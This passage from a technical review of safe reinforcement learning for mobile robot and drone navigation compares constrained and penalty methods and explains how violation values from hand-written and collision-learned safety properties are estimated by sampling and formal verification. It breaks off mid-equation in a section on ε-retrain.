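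*Saute RL* shows that average cost can fall while the highest costs rise. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, Stooke and colleagues' version of the Lagrangian method lowered mean cost from 19.88 to 13.72 compared with unconstrained training, but the 99th percentile rose from about 68 to 83. A CVaR version lowered the mean to 1.02 and the 90th percentile to 0, but its 99th percentile was still 39, and its task score fell from 2.96 to 2.72.

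He and colleagues applied a CVaR constraint to the TurtleBot3, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and a threshold of 10. Their critic predicts the spread of future cost instead of its average. The policy receives its remaining cost budget as an extra input, since a laser scan alone doesn't show how much cost the robot has accumulated. The multiplier responds to the mean cost plus the estimated cutoff $u$, a proxy for CVaR.

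He and colleagues' policy reached the goal in 98.3% of trials and collided in 1.7%. RCPO, adapted to the same learning algorithm, reached the goal in 90.0% and collided in 4.0%, and a Lagrangian method that constrained expected cost collided in 36.0%. The test used only ten start and goal pairs and five training seeds, so the top two methods differed by about one collision. Two other CVaR methods collided in 12.0% and 24.0% of trials, more often than RCPO, so constraining the tail does not guarantee a safer robot. In He and colleagues' method, focusing on a smaller, worse tail raised success from 86.0% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 98.3% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

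### The case for penalties, and the reply

Marchesini and colleagues subtract their violation value from the reward at each step, as a penalty. Their best argument for this over a constraint is that the violation value depends on what the current policy would do near the robot's present state, so it changes with every update, and a cost critic trained on earlier behaviour would lag behind. A penalty needs no such critic, so the robot doesn't have to collide repeatedly to train one. They add that a badly chosen threshold makes a constrained method too permissive or too restrictive, and that constraints can limit exploration and leave the robot stuck with poor behaviour.

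Two of their other arguments are weaker. They say that a penalty can leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a constraint rules policies out, but they concede in a footnote that this doesn't hold in navigation, where a safe policy has to avoid obstacles. They also cite RCPO as evidence for penalties instead of constraints. But Tessler and colleagues argued for constraints, which remove the need to choose the penalty weight by hand, and RCPO has a constraint threshold. RCPO does show that a constrained method can work without a separate cost critic.

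Experimental evidence on Lagrangian methods is mixed. In Marchesini and colleagues' tests where collisions did not end the episode, Lagrangian PPO mostly stayed within its cost threshold, which they had set to the average cost of PPO with a collision penalty. But it reached the fewest goals and did not learn to navigate effectively among moving obstacles. *GUARD*, which covers more robots and tasks, found Lagrangian methods the safest family overall, although they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. These methods are sensitive to their settings, so one weak result with one threshold is not much evidence against constraints in general.

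Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the fullest reply in defence of thresholds in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general. They argue that a threshold has a meaning that a weight lacks. Anyone can check a limit of "at most one unit of cost per episode", and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a weight from 0.04 to 0.03 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

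Ramirez and colleagues also prove, with a small mathematical example, that for some problems no fixed weight gives the right answer. The Lagrangian method does find the answer in their example, but only with a damped update, because the plain update does not converge. No fixed weight works for the two-route problem either if the cost threshold is 1. Every weight below 0.033 gives a cost of 6 and every weight above it gives 0, while the best permitted policy drives through the obstacle on one trip in six.

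They also complain that fixed weights are hard to tune. On a classification task with a target of 70%, they tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. None of their experiments involves reinforcement learning, where cost measurements are noisier and depend on the policy's behaviour.

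Ramirez and colleagues would use penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Avoiding all collisions seems to be such a requirement, but a threshold of zero causes a problem for the Lagrangian method. Because cost can't be negative, the multiplier grows after every collision and can never decrease. Training ends up with a very large penalty, which can teach a robot to stand still. Marzari and colleagues also warn that very low thresholds can produce policies that fail at the task.

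### Fixed and learned weights on a quadrotor

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches on a four-rotor drone. The task is not mapless, because the policy receives the position and size of every obstacle. Training also relies less on trial and error than PPO does, because the program uses the simulator's equations to calculate how a change in the network would alter the flight. However, the question about weights is the same, and the simulated drone can fly through obstacles, as the TurtleBot3 can pass through non-terminal obstacles.

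Their safety cost rises as the drone nears an obstacle and levels off once the drone is inside it. They use a smooth approximation of the cost's maximum over the flight instead of its sum, so one close call counts for more than a long series of mild ones. They tested each policy on 10,240 flights among four cylinders. The last column gives the clearance that 95% of flights kept, with negative numbers for distance inside an obstacle.

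| Training method | Reached goal | Collided | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 4 | 100.0% | 99.23% | −0.662 m |
| Fixed weight 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | −0.044 m |
| Fixed weight 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | +0.081 m |
| Learned multiplier | 100.0% | 0.44% | +0.018 m |
| B2N, an earlier penalty method | 100.0% | 0.00% | +0.665 m |

With a fixed weight of 4, the drone flew straight through the obstacles and collided on nearly every flight, and with a fixed weight of 32 it rarely arrived. The learned multiplier avoided both failures even though it settled at only 2.29, so its final value cannot explain the result. The multiplier started at 8, so the policy may have learned to go around obstacles early in training and then needed only a smaller weight to keep doing so. Tan and colleagues report no run with a fixed weight of 8, or any other value between 4 and 16, so it is hard to say how much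 of the benefit came from adapting the weight.

The constrained policy also exceeded its safety-cost threshold, averaging 0.571 in test flights against the 0.35 set in training. Collisions were still rare, but they were counted only when the centre of the drone entered an obstacle, so the count excludes flights in which only a rotor would have hit one.

B2N, which uses a fixed penalty with a different cost function, had no collisions and the widest clearance in this test, so a well-chosen penalty can be very safe. The policy trained with the learned multiplier flew faster and more smoothly, with a 31.2% lower task cost. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and moved them closer together, it reached the goal in 99.0% of flights, compared with 58.3% for B2N, though both policies hit obstacles.

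Thresholds can be as hard to choose as weights. Tan and colleagues also ran CGPO, a constrained method that limits the total safety cost over a flight. With a threshold of 5, it reached the goal in 10.3% of flights. With a threshold of 40, it reached the goal in 97.7% but collided in 92.75%. The total predicts collisions poorly because a long flight at a moderate distance from obstacles can accumulate as much cost as a short flight that ends inside one. The total scored 0.697 at separating colliding flights from safe ones, and the approximate maximum scored 0.998, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

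## How is a violation value computed from hard-coded properties?

Marchesini and colleagues subtract a violation value from the reward. They compute it from a few hand-written driving rules, such as not going forward when an obstacle is close in front. Each rule specifies a range of sensor readings and an action to avoid there. A program then calculates how much of that range would lead the policy to take the forbidden action.

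### The forward rule

A rule of this kind is a safety property, and it has two parts. The precondition gives an interval for every input of the network. Together the intervals define the property region, the set of observations to which the rule applies. The postcondition names the action that the policy must not choose there. The forward rule is

$$x_5 \in [0, 0.05]\ \wedge\ x_0,\dots,x_4,x_6,\dots,x_{10} \in [0,1]\ \wedge\ x_{11},x_{12} \in [-1,1]\ \implies\ a \neq 4$$

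Here $x_0$ to $x_{10}$ are the 11 laser readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x_5$ comes from the laser that points straight ahead. The last two inputs are the distance and heading of the goal, and action 4 is driving forward. Only $x_5$ has a narrow interval. The other inputs cover their full range, so the rule applies whatever the other lasers detect and wherever the goal is.

Marchesini and colleagues set the 0.05 by measuring the smallest distance at which the robot, moving at top speed, could still turn away from an obstacle in front of it. A faster robot covers more ground while it turns, so it would need a wider interval. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) gives a similar example in physical units. The scale runs up to one metre and the robot needs seven centimetres, so the interval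 is [0, 0.07].

Two more rules forbid turning left when an obstacle is close on the left, and turning right when one is close on the right. The regions overlap, so a robot in a corner can be subject to two rules at once.

A designer can also make a region much narrower. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a forward rule for a robot with five lasers. The rule applies only if the front reading is at most 0.05, the readings on either side are between 0.03 and 0.08, and the outermost two are at least 0.95. The same policy can do well on this region and badly on the broad one, so a violation value means little unless the reader knows the region.

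### From a rule to a percentage

The violation value is the share of the property region in which the policy chooses the forbidden action:

$$V = \frac{\text{volume of the part of the region where the policy chooses the forbidden action}}{\text{volume of the whole region}}$$

A value of 0.76 on the forward rule means the policy would drive forward at 76% of the points in the region. All points count equally, including combinations of readings the robot may never encounter.

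The idea comes from *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), which introduced "safe and violation rates" because total reward was not enough to judge a network's reliability. The rates were then used only to test networks after training. Marchesini and colleagues wanted to use the violation rate during training, which required a much faster calculation.

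### The sampling algorithm

Their solution is to estimate the share from random points. At a given step, the program does the following:

1. It finds every property whose region contains the robot's current observation.
2. It draws $m$ random points from each of those regions.
3. It runs the policy network on all the points.
4. It counts the points at which the forbidden action gets the highest score.
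5. It divides the count by the total number of points. The result is the estimated violation value.
6. It subtracts that value from the reward for the step.

The robot doesn't move during this computation. The points are lists of numbers, so the program can check thousands of dangerous observations without causing a collision.

Suppose a small network scores three actions, forward, left and right, and forward is forbidden. The program draws four points from the region:

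| Point | Forward | Left | Right | Chosen action | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Forward | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Left | No |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Forward | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Right | No |

Two of the four points are violations, so the estimate is 0.5. To find them quickly, the program adds a layer to the network that subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score. For the first point this gives 0, −2 and −1. No result is above zero, so no other action scores higher than forward, and the point is a violation. If two rules apply, the program pools their points, so a policy that breaks one rule at 80% of its points and the other at 20% gets a value of 0.5.

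Point 4 shows a slip in the published definition. Marchesini and colleagues write the postcondition as an inequality that requires the forbidden action to score lower than every other action. Point 4 fails that test because forward, the forbidden action, scores higher than left, even though the robot turns right. Their algorithm counts only points where the forbidden action scores highest, which matches the rule as stated in words, and Marzari's thesis corrects the inequality.

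The algorithm in Marzari's thesis also counts only the policy's most probable action, although during training a PPO policy draws its action at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If forward is the unsafe action and has a probability of 0.45, while left has 0.55, the algorithm counts no violation, even though the robot would drive forward almost half the time. The penalty formula in the same chapter averages over the policy's random choices and would count this point as 0.45.

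### What the penalty does in training

The penalty is large compared with the reward for an ordinary step. In the earlier example of the two routes, the robot gained about 0.05 per step for getting closer to the goal. A single step with a violation value of 0.76 cancels the reward from more than 15 such steps.

With a hard-coded region, the expected penalty is the same for a front reading of 0.01 as for one of 0.04, because the program samples the whole region in both cases. It also doesn't depend on the robot's action on that step, so a robot that turns away gets the same expected penalty as one that drives on.

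The total penalty falls if the robot spends fewer steps in the region or if the policy chooses forward at fewer points inside it. PPO responds directly only to the first, because it treats each recorded reward as a fixed number and doesn't calculate how changing the network would change the penalty. The robot still has a reason to turn, since turning away from the obstacle takes it out of the region and stops the penalties.

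Because the penalty changes with the policy, the same observation and action can produce different rewards at different times, which breaks the Markov assumption. Marzari tried to restore it by giving the network its own action probabilities and the current training step as extra inputs, but the robot then learned more slowly, so Marzari left them out of the main experiments.

Hard-coded properties also do not cover every situation. In one of the rooms with fixed obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than one hard-coded property applied when the program needed a violation value. They therefore added a property generated from each collision.

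### Why an exact answer is hard to compute

A random sample can miss a small area of bad decisions, but formal verification can't. In its basic form, it determines only whether the region contains any point where the policy chooses the forbidden action.

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units, which are usually ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula. But a navigation network with two layers of 64 units has $2^{128}$ possible on-off patterns, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Good tools rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

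The problem is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to confirm a violating point, but finding one may be very hard. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that the harder task of counting all the violating points is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic formula. Their proof turns a formula into a network in which each solution corresponds to exactly one violating point. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that verification can be difficult even for small networks.

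A yes-or-no answer also gives little information when the rule is as broad as the forward rule. Almost any policy will break it somewhere, so the answer is "yes" both for a policy that breaks it at one point in a million and for one that breaks it nearly everywhere.

### ProVe: cutting the region into pieces

Corsi and colleagues built a tool called ProVe to measure the share. It takes the intervals that define the region and calculates, layer by layer, the range of scores each action could receive. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the whole region is safe. If its lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the whole region is a violation. Otherwise, the ranges overlap, and ProVe cuts the region in two and repeats the calculation on each piece.

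Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, a forward score of $3x$ and a left score of $1 + x$. Forward is forbidden, and it wins whenever $x$ is above 0.5, so the violation value is 50%. Cutting the region in half settles nothing, but cutting it into quarters settles two of them:

| Piece | Forward score | Left score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.25 | Safe |
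| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.5 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 1.5 to 1.75 | Undecided |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2.25 to 3 | 1.75 to 2 | Violation |

The violation value must therefore be between 25% and 75%. Another round of cuts narrows the range to 37.5% to 62.5%, and each further round halves the undecided part.

A real network has many more inputs to cut. Halving each of 13 inputs once gives 8,192 pieces, and halving them all again gives about 67 million. To handle this many, ProVe processes pieces in parallel on a graphics card and discards those it has settled. It also stops cutting at a minimum size. For their navigation robot, Corsi and colleagues set this size to the precision of the laser scanner.

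### Exact and approximate counting

The exact method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* also cuts the region in half repeatedly, but it can use any standard verifier to judge the pieces. It runs the verifier twice on each piece, once to look for a violating point and once to look for a safe one. If there is no violating point, the piece counts as 0% violating, and if there is no safe point, it counts as 100%. If the piece contains both, the method cuts it again. In a worked example with two inputs in steps of 0.01, the method found 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%.

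Exact counting is slow. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore added an approximate method, CountingProVe. It cuts the region in two so that each side should hold about half of the violating points, picks one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After ten cuts, for example, the last piece should hold about 1/1,024 of the violating points. The method then scales the count up to estimate the total for the whole region.

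To get a reliable lower bound, CountingProVe shrinks each estimate slightly and keeps the smallest of many. With the study's settings, the shrunken estimates average 98.6% of the true value, so the chance that a given estimate is too high is below 98.6%. The smallest of 350 estimates is too high only if all 350 are, and the chance of that is less than 0.986 to the power of 350, or about 0.8%. Counting safe points in the same way gives an upper bound. On a network with a true violation value of 20.78%, CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes.

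ε-ProVe, a later and much faster tool, keeps the repeated cutting but replaces the interval calculations with random samples (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*). It tests 3,500 points in each piece. If all of them are safe, it marks the piece as safe, and if all are violations, it marks the piece as a violation. Otherwise it cuts the piece again. These settings give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every piece marked as safe is safe.

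On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe found that 78.50% of the region was safe in 0.4 seconds, while exact counting gave 79.1% after 234 minutes. On a mapless navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 60.6 seconds and found 64.72% safe, which puts the violation value at no more than about 35%. A million plain random samples gave 67.59% safe in 0.6 seconds. Plain sampling is therefore the better choice if only the percentage is needed, but ε-ProVe also shows where the safe and unsafe areas are, which could help a designer decide what to retrain.

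The newest tools produce such maps faster. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that exact mapping of the unsafe area took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. ε-ProVe covered 90.5% of that area in 0.65 seconds, and a newer tool, RF-ProVe, covered the same share in 0.3 seconds. On a harder task, RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds, while ε-ProVe covered 85.0% in 260 seconds. All these tools check single decisions, so none proves that a robot will complete a trip without a collision.

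### How accurate is the estimate?

Marchesini and colleagues compared their sampling estimate with ProVe on ten policies, which they saved at random moments during training. The table gives the average violation value for each rule:

| Rule | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle on the left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
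| Obstacle on the right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Computation time | 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

If a training run needed 100,000 violation values, ProVe would take about six months to compute them, and sampling would take about an hour and a half. Using 10,000 samples instead of 100 adds only 0.007 seconds, because the network can process them all in one batch.

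Marchesini and colleagues report an average error of 0.69% with 100 samples. That figure is the gap between the two means, 0.53 percentage points, divided by 76.53. It shows that the estimates are about right on average, but an individual estimate can be much further off. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $m$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With $p = 0.76$ and $m = 100$, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points. For a policy with a true violation value of 76%, 95% of estimates would fall between about 68% and 84%. Averaging over ten policies and three rules removes most of this scatter.

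The mean estimate from sampling also differs from ProVe's mean by 0.36 percentage points, and more sampling does not remove the gap. With 10,000 samples for each of the ten policies and three rules, the estimate uses 300,000 points, so its standard error should be about 0.08 percentage points if the samples are independent, less than a quarter of the gap. ProVe's figure may be slightly too high, because ProVe stops cutting pieces at a minimum size and, according to the 2023 counting study, an incomplete verifier (one that can't settle every piece) may lead to overcounting. A gap this small makes little difference to a training penalty.

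Random scatter in single estimates is also tolerable in training, because the errors are as likely to be high as low and largely cancel out over thousands of steps. They matter more when someone uses the estimates to choose between finished policies. If two policies have true values of 20% and 22%, the worse policy would get the lower estimate about a third of the time with 100 samples each, but almost never with 10,000 each.

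### How many samples are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds whatever the true violation value is. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimate from $m$ independent samples, then

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

To keep the chance of an error of $\epsilon$ or more below $\delta$, set the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solve for $m$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

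For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The formula then gives $3.689 / 0.0002$, or about 18,400 samples. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many. The table shows what different sample sizes achieve:

| Samples | Standard error near 76% | Largest error at 95% confidence (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 13.6 points |
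| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 18,400 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible value of $p$. If the true value is known to be near 76%, about 7,000 samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point.

The 2023 paper gave no such guarantee. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added one in the journal version of the work, and Marzari's thesis sets out the proof. It uses a different inequality, the Chernoff bound, and arrives at

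$$m \ge \frac{3}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Keeping the error to at most five points with 99% confidence requires about 6,357 samples. The thesis's experiments use 10,000, which limits the error to four points at the same confidence.

The Chernoff version requires six times as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same guarantee of five percentage points at 99% confidence with 1,060 samples. With 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the error within 1.6 points at that confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses the Hoeffding formula for policies with memory.

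Each guarantee covers one estimate for one policy and one region. At 99% confidence, if a training run computes 100,000 estimates, around 1,000 could miss the stated accuracy. Both guarantees also concern only the share of the region that violates the property, so they do not bound how often the robot will collide.

An error of a few points matters more when the violation value is small. If a policy makes the wrong choice in 1% of the region, 100 samples will contain no violation about 37% of the time, and the robot will receive no penalty. Even 10,000 samples without a violation show only that the true value is probably below 0.03%. Marzari points out that the number of samples needed to detect a violation grows without limit as the violation value approaches zero, and attributes this to the difficulty of the counting problem.

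Proving that the value is exactly zero requires formal verification. For a second mapless navigation network, ε-ProVe marked the whole region as safe, and a million random samples contained no violation. Marzari and colleagues then ran the formal verifier VeriNet, which confirmed that the policy never chose the forbidden action in the region.

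## How are safety properties learned from collisions?

Hand-written rules cover only the dangers their author foresaw. The alternative is to build the rules from collisions. When the simulated robot hits something, a program looks up the sensor readings from just before the collision and the move the robot made, then forbids that move in similar situations.

### Where hand-written rules fall short

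To write a good rule, a designer has to know the shape of the obstacles, whether they move, and the robot's size and speed. Even then, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Marzari and colleagues note that earlier studies settled for three to five broad rules.

Moving obstacles require more hand-written rules. A robot that only drives forward among fixed boxes has little risk of a collision from behind, but a moving cylinder can hit it from any side. Marzari and colleagues therefore had to add rules for the robot's back when they wrote a set for comparison. The distances in the rules also become unreliable. The forward rule's 0.05 gives the robot enough room to turn away from a stationary obstacle, but not from an approaching one.

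Safety properties are even harder to write for robots with complex dynamics. "Obstacle close on the left" is easy to write as an interval on one laser reading, but there is no such simple description of the joint angles and speeds from which a four-legged robot will fall.

### From a collision to a box

Marzari and colleagues' answer in 2023 was Collection and Refinement of Online Properties (CROP). It works as follows:

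1. The robot makes a move and collides, and the simulator returns a positive cost.
2. The program takes the observation from just before the collision and turns each input $x_i$ into an interval $[x_i - b,\ x_i]$, where $b$ is a small number. Together the intervals form a box, which becomes the property region.
3. It makes the robot's last move the forbidden action in that box.
4. It looks in its store for a similar box with the same forbidden action. If it finds one, it merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new box separately.
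5. It estimates the violation value by sampling 10,000 points, as with hard-coded properties, and subtracts the result from the reward.
6. At the start of the next episode, it empties the store.

Suppose a robot with five lasers drives forward into an obstacle, and its last readings are 1, 0.08, 0.05, 0.08 and 1. With $b = 0.05$, the box is [0.95, 1], [0.03, 0.08], [0, 0.05], [0.03, 0.08] and [0.95, 1], and the forbidden action is driving forward.

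The intervals extend only towards shorter distances. Marzari explains in the thesis that this avoids observations that may be impossible. It also makes sense for lasers, because a move that hit an obstacle at one distance will probably hit a closer one. It makes less sense for the goal's distance and heading, but the definition covers those inputs too. If the definition is taken literally, a learned property applies only when the goal is in roughly the same place as before the collision, whereas the hand-written forward rule applies wherever the goal is.

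CROP calculates the penalty only when the robot collides, so a robot that passes close to a wall without hitting it gets no penalty. The penalty is at most 1, the amount that Marzari's simplest comparison method subtracts for every collision. Unlike that fixed amount, CROP's penalty depends on the policy. It is close to 1 if the policy would make the same move almost everywhere in the box, and close to 0 if the collision came from a random exploratory move that the policy would seldom choose.

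CROP always treats the last move before a collision as the cause, which may be wrong. If a cylinder rolls into a robot that is standing still, CROP forbids standing still in that situation. Moving away might have prevented the collision, or the robot might already have been trapped several steps earlier.

Emptying the store keeps it from growing without limit in rooms where the robot collides often. It also means that CROP keeps no property beyond the episode in which the robot collided, so any lasting effect is in the policy's weights.

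### When are two boxes similar?

A robot can drive forward into an obstacle straight ahead or clip one on its left. The forbidden move is the same, but the situations are different, and a box that covered both would cover a great deal of harmless space in between. CROP keeps boxes apart with a rule that uses a danger interval $D$, the range of readings that may signal an imminent collision, and a merging threshold $\tau$. Two boxes $X$ and $X'$ are *not* similar if, for at least one input $i$,

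$$\bigl(X_i \subseteq D\ \text{ or }\ X'_i \subseteq D\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{gap}(X_i, X'_i) > \tau$$

The gap is the shortest distance between the two intervals, and it is zero if they overlap. Marzari and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1, and their example uses $D = [0, 0.09]$. The table applies the rule to two forward collisions:

| Laser | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle on the left | Either in $D$? | Gap | Keeps them apart? |
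|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.95, 1] | [0.04, 0.09] | Yes | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | [0.95, 1] | [0, 0.05] | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | [0.01, 0.06] | [0.95, 1] | Yes | 0.89 | Yes |
| 4 | [0.03, 0.08] | [0.95, 1] | Yes | 0.87 | Yes |
| 5 | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] | No | 0 | No |

One "yes" in the last column would have been enough. An input has no influence if neither of its intervals lies in $D$, however far apart the intervals are. This makes sense for lasers, since it rarely matters whether a distant wall is at 0.4 or 0.9. But the rule as written also applies to the goal inputs, so a heading interval of [0.01, 0.06] lies in $D$ and counts as dangerous, even though it only means that the goal is almost straight ahead.

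The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It compares a new box only with stored boxes that already contain the observation from before the collision. If two boxes contain the same observation, their intervals overlap on every input, so the gap would always be zero and the similarity rule would be pointless. The pseudocode also adds new boxes only during such a comparison, so an empty store would stay empty. The thesis repeats the same loop, so the working code presumably differs from both.

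### What a merge adds

CROP merges two similar boxes by taking the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits for each input. Suppose the robot collides twice in one episode while making the same move, and the goal inputs are the same but all 21 laser readings are 0.03 lower the second time. A reading that was 0.08 and then 0.05 has the intervals [0.03, 0.08] and [0, 0.05], which merge into [0, 0.08].

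Each laser interval has grown from 0.05 to 0.08, which looks modest. But the volume of a box is the product of all its sides, so the merged box is larger than either original by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.08}{0.05}\right)^{21} = 1.6^{21} \approx 19{,}300$$

The two original boxes together fill about 0.01% of the merged box, so if the program draws 10,000 random points from it, on average only about one will land in either original. The violation value therefore reflects almost entirely how the policy behaves in situations that nobody observed to be unsafe. Each original box was itself extrapolated from a single collision.

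The extrapolation may still be right. In one published example, a merged box forbids driving forward when two neighbouring lasers read at most 0.06 and 0.07 and the laser next to them reads anywhere from 0.25 to 0.7. Driving forward is a bad idea there whatever the third laser reads. In cases like this, merging removes an irrelevant detail and brings the learned rule closer to one a person would write.

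However, CROP cannot detect a wrong merge. If the robot later makes the forbidden move inside the box without hitting anything, the box neither shrinks nor disappears. Merging can also widen the interval for the reading that made a situation dangerous. For example, the intervals [0.04, 0.09] and [0.15, 0.20] are only 0.06 apart, so this input allows them to merge into [0.04, 0.20], which no longer fits inside $D$. The new interval can then merge with any other interval outside $D$, however distant, unless another input prevents the merge. Emptying the store after each episode limits how far this can go.

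### What is still hard-coded

CROP removes the need to write each rule by hand, but a person still has to make several choices:

| Choice | Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Collision signal | Positive cost on contact | Which events produce a property |
| Initial box side | A small number, 0.05 in examples | How much space one collision condemns |
| Danger interval | [0, 0.09] in the example | Which readings can keep boxes apart |
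| Merging threshold | 0.1 | How readily boxes combine |

Marzari and colleagues' claim that setting the initial box side takes none of the knowledge behind a hand-written distance is only partly convincing. They say the side can be arbitrarily small because merging will reshape the box, but merging can only enlarge a box, so a side that starts too large stays too large. In later work on an aquatic drone, Marzari set the side to 0.2 to reflect the drone's dimensions, its top speed and an assumed water current, which is the same kind of knowledge a designer needs for a hand-written rule.

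The danger interval also depends on the robot. Its upper limit of 0.09, like the 0.05 in the forward rule, is a judgement about what counts as too close.

Raising the merging threshold produces fewer, broader properties. Laser readings run from 0 to 1, so with a threshold of 1, differences in laser readings could never prevent two boxes from being merged. Marzari and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise between the number of properties and the information they carry. CROP learns which combinations of readings and moves lead to collisions, the part a person would find hardest to list.

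### The journal version

A 2025 journal article by Marzari and colleagues combined CROP with the sampling method of Marchesini and colleagues. Marchesini's group had already generated a safety property from each collision and used it alongside the hand-written rules, but had not kept a store of these properties or merged them. In the journal article, the penalty comes only from CROP's properties. The article also adds the guarantee on sample size and the attempt to restore the Markov property, both described in the previous section.

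The rules for creating and merging boxes are essentially the same as in 2023, though the danger interval and merging threshold are now explicit inputs to the algorithm. Marzari and colleagues also used the collected boxes to tighten the hand-written rules they use to check finished policies. Collecting and sampling properties added at most 30% to PPO's training time, comparable to the extra time the methods with a cost critic needed.

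Marzari's thesis acknowledges two main limitations. The method works only on lists of numbers, such as laser readings, and would need further work to handle sequences of observations. Lowering a laser reading by 0.05 describes a robot slightly closer to a wall, but changing every pixel of a camera image by a small amount produces noise rather than the view from a nearby position. A version for images would need some model of how the scene changes as the robot moves.

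The other limitation is that CROP does not guarantee safety during training, because the robot has to collide before CROP can create a property. Marzari acknowledges that among fixed obstacles CROP reduced collisions more slowly than the other methods, although it ended with good results. Constrained methods that rely on deep networks do not guarantee safety during training either, so Marzari recommends formally verifying the finished policy.

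### ε-retrain: practising where the robot crashed

In their 2025 overview, Marzari and colleagues describe ε-retrain, which uses the collected regions as an alternative to the penalty. The method starts later episodes in situations like those in which the robot collided, without interrupting the episode in which the collision occurs. Like the collision budget of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, this gives the robot more practice in difficult spots.

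After a collision, the program builds a box from the previous observation, as CROP does, but uses it as a set of places to start later episodes and doesn't record a forbidden action. This box is called a retrain area. Each episode starts from a retrain area with probability ε and from an ordinary random start otherwise. Some combinations of readings inside a box may not exist anywhere in the room, so the simulator sets up a similar situation instead.

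The program stores up to 500 areas and doesn't clear them between episodes. For navigation, Marzari and colleagues set the initial side of each box to 0.025, based on the precision of the simulated laser scanner. Their merging rule is stricter than CROP's. Two areas merge only if, for every input, their lower limits differ by at most 0.03 and so do their upper limits. With no danger interval, a distant wall counts as much as a close obstacle.

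This rule prevents the runaway growth that CROP allows. A new box has a side of 0.025 and must match the old one to within 0.03 at both ends, so no merged interval can become wider than 0.055. But the boxes start so small that merging two new ones that differ by 0.03 in all 20 laser inputs produces a box with about seven million times the volume of either. An unrepresentative box does less harm here than in CROP, because it only gives the robot a less useful place to practise, while in CROP it would penalize the robot for a move that might be safe.

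ε starts at 1, so once the first retrain area exists, nearly every episode begins near an earlier collision. ε then falls steadily over the first three-quarters of training. Marzari and colleagues argue that it should decline towards zero so that training doesn't get stuck on an unusual set of starting points. Yet the best setting in their search had a minimum of 0.5, so half of the episodes at the end of training still began in retrain areas.

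They also prove a result about how restarts affect learning. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, comes with a theory that guarantees improvement by limiting the error in its forecast of a new policy's return. With mixed starting points, the limit becomes

$$\text{error} \le c\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,k + \varepsilon\,k'\bigr] \le c\,k$$

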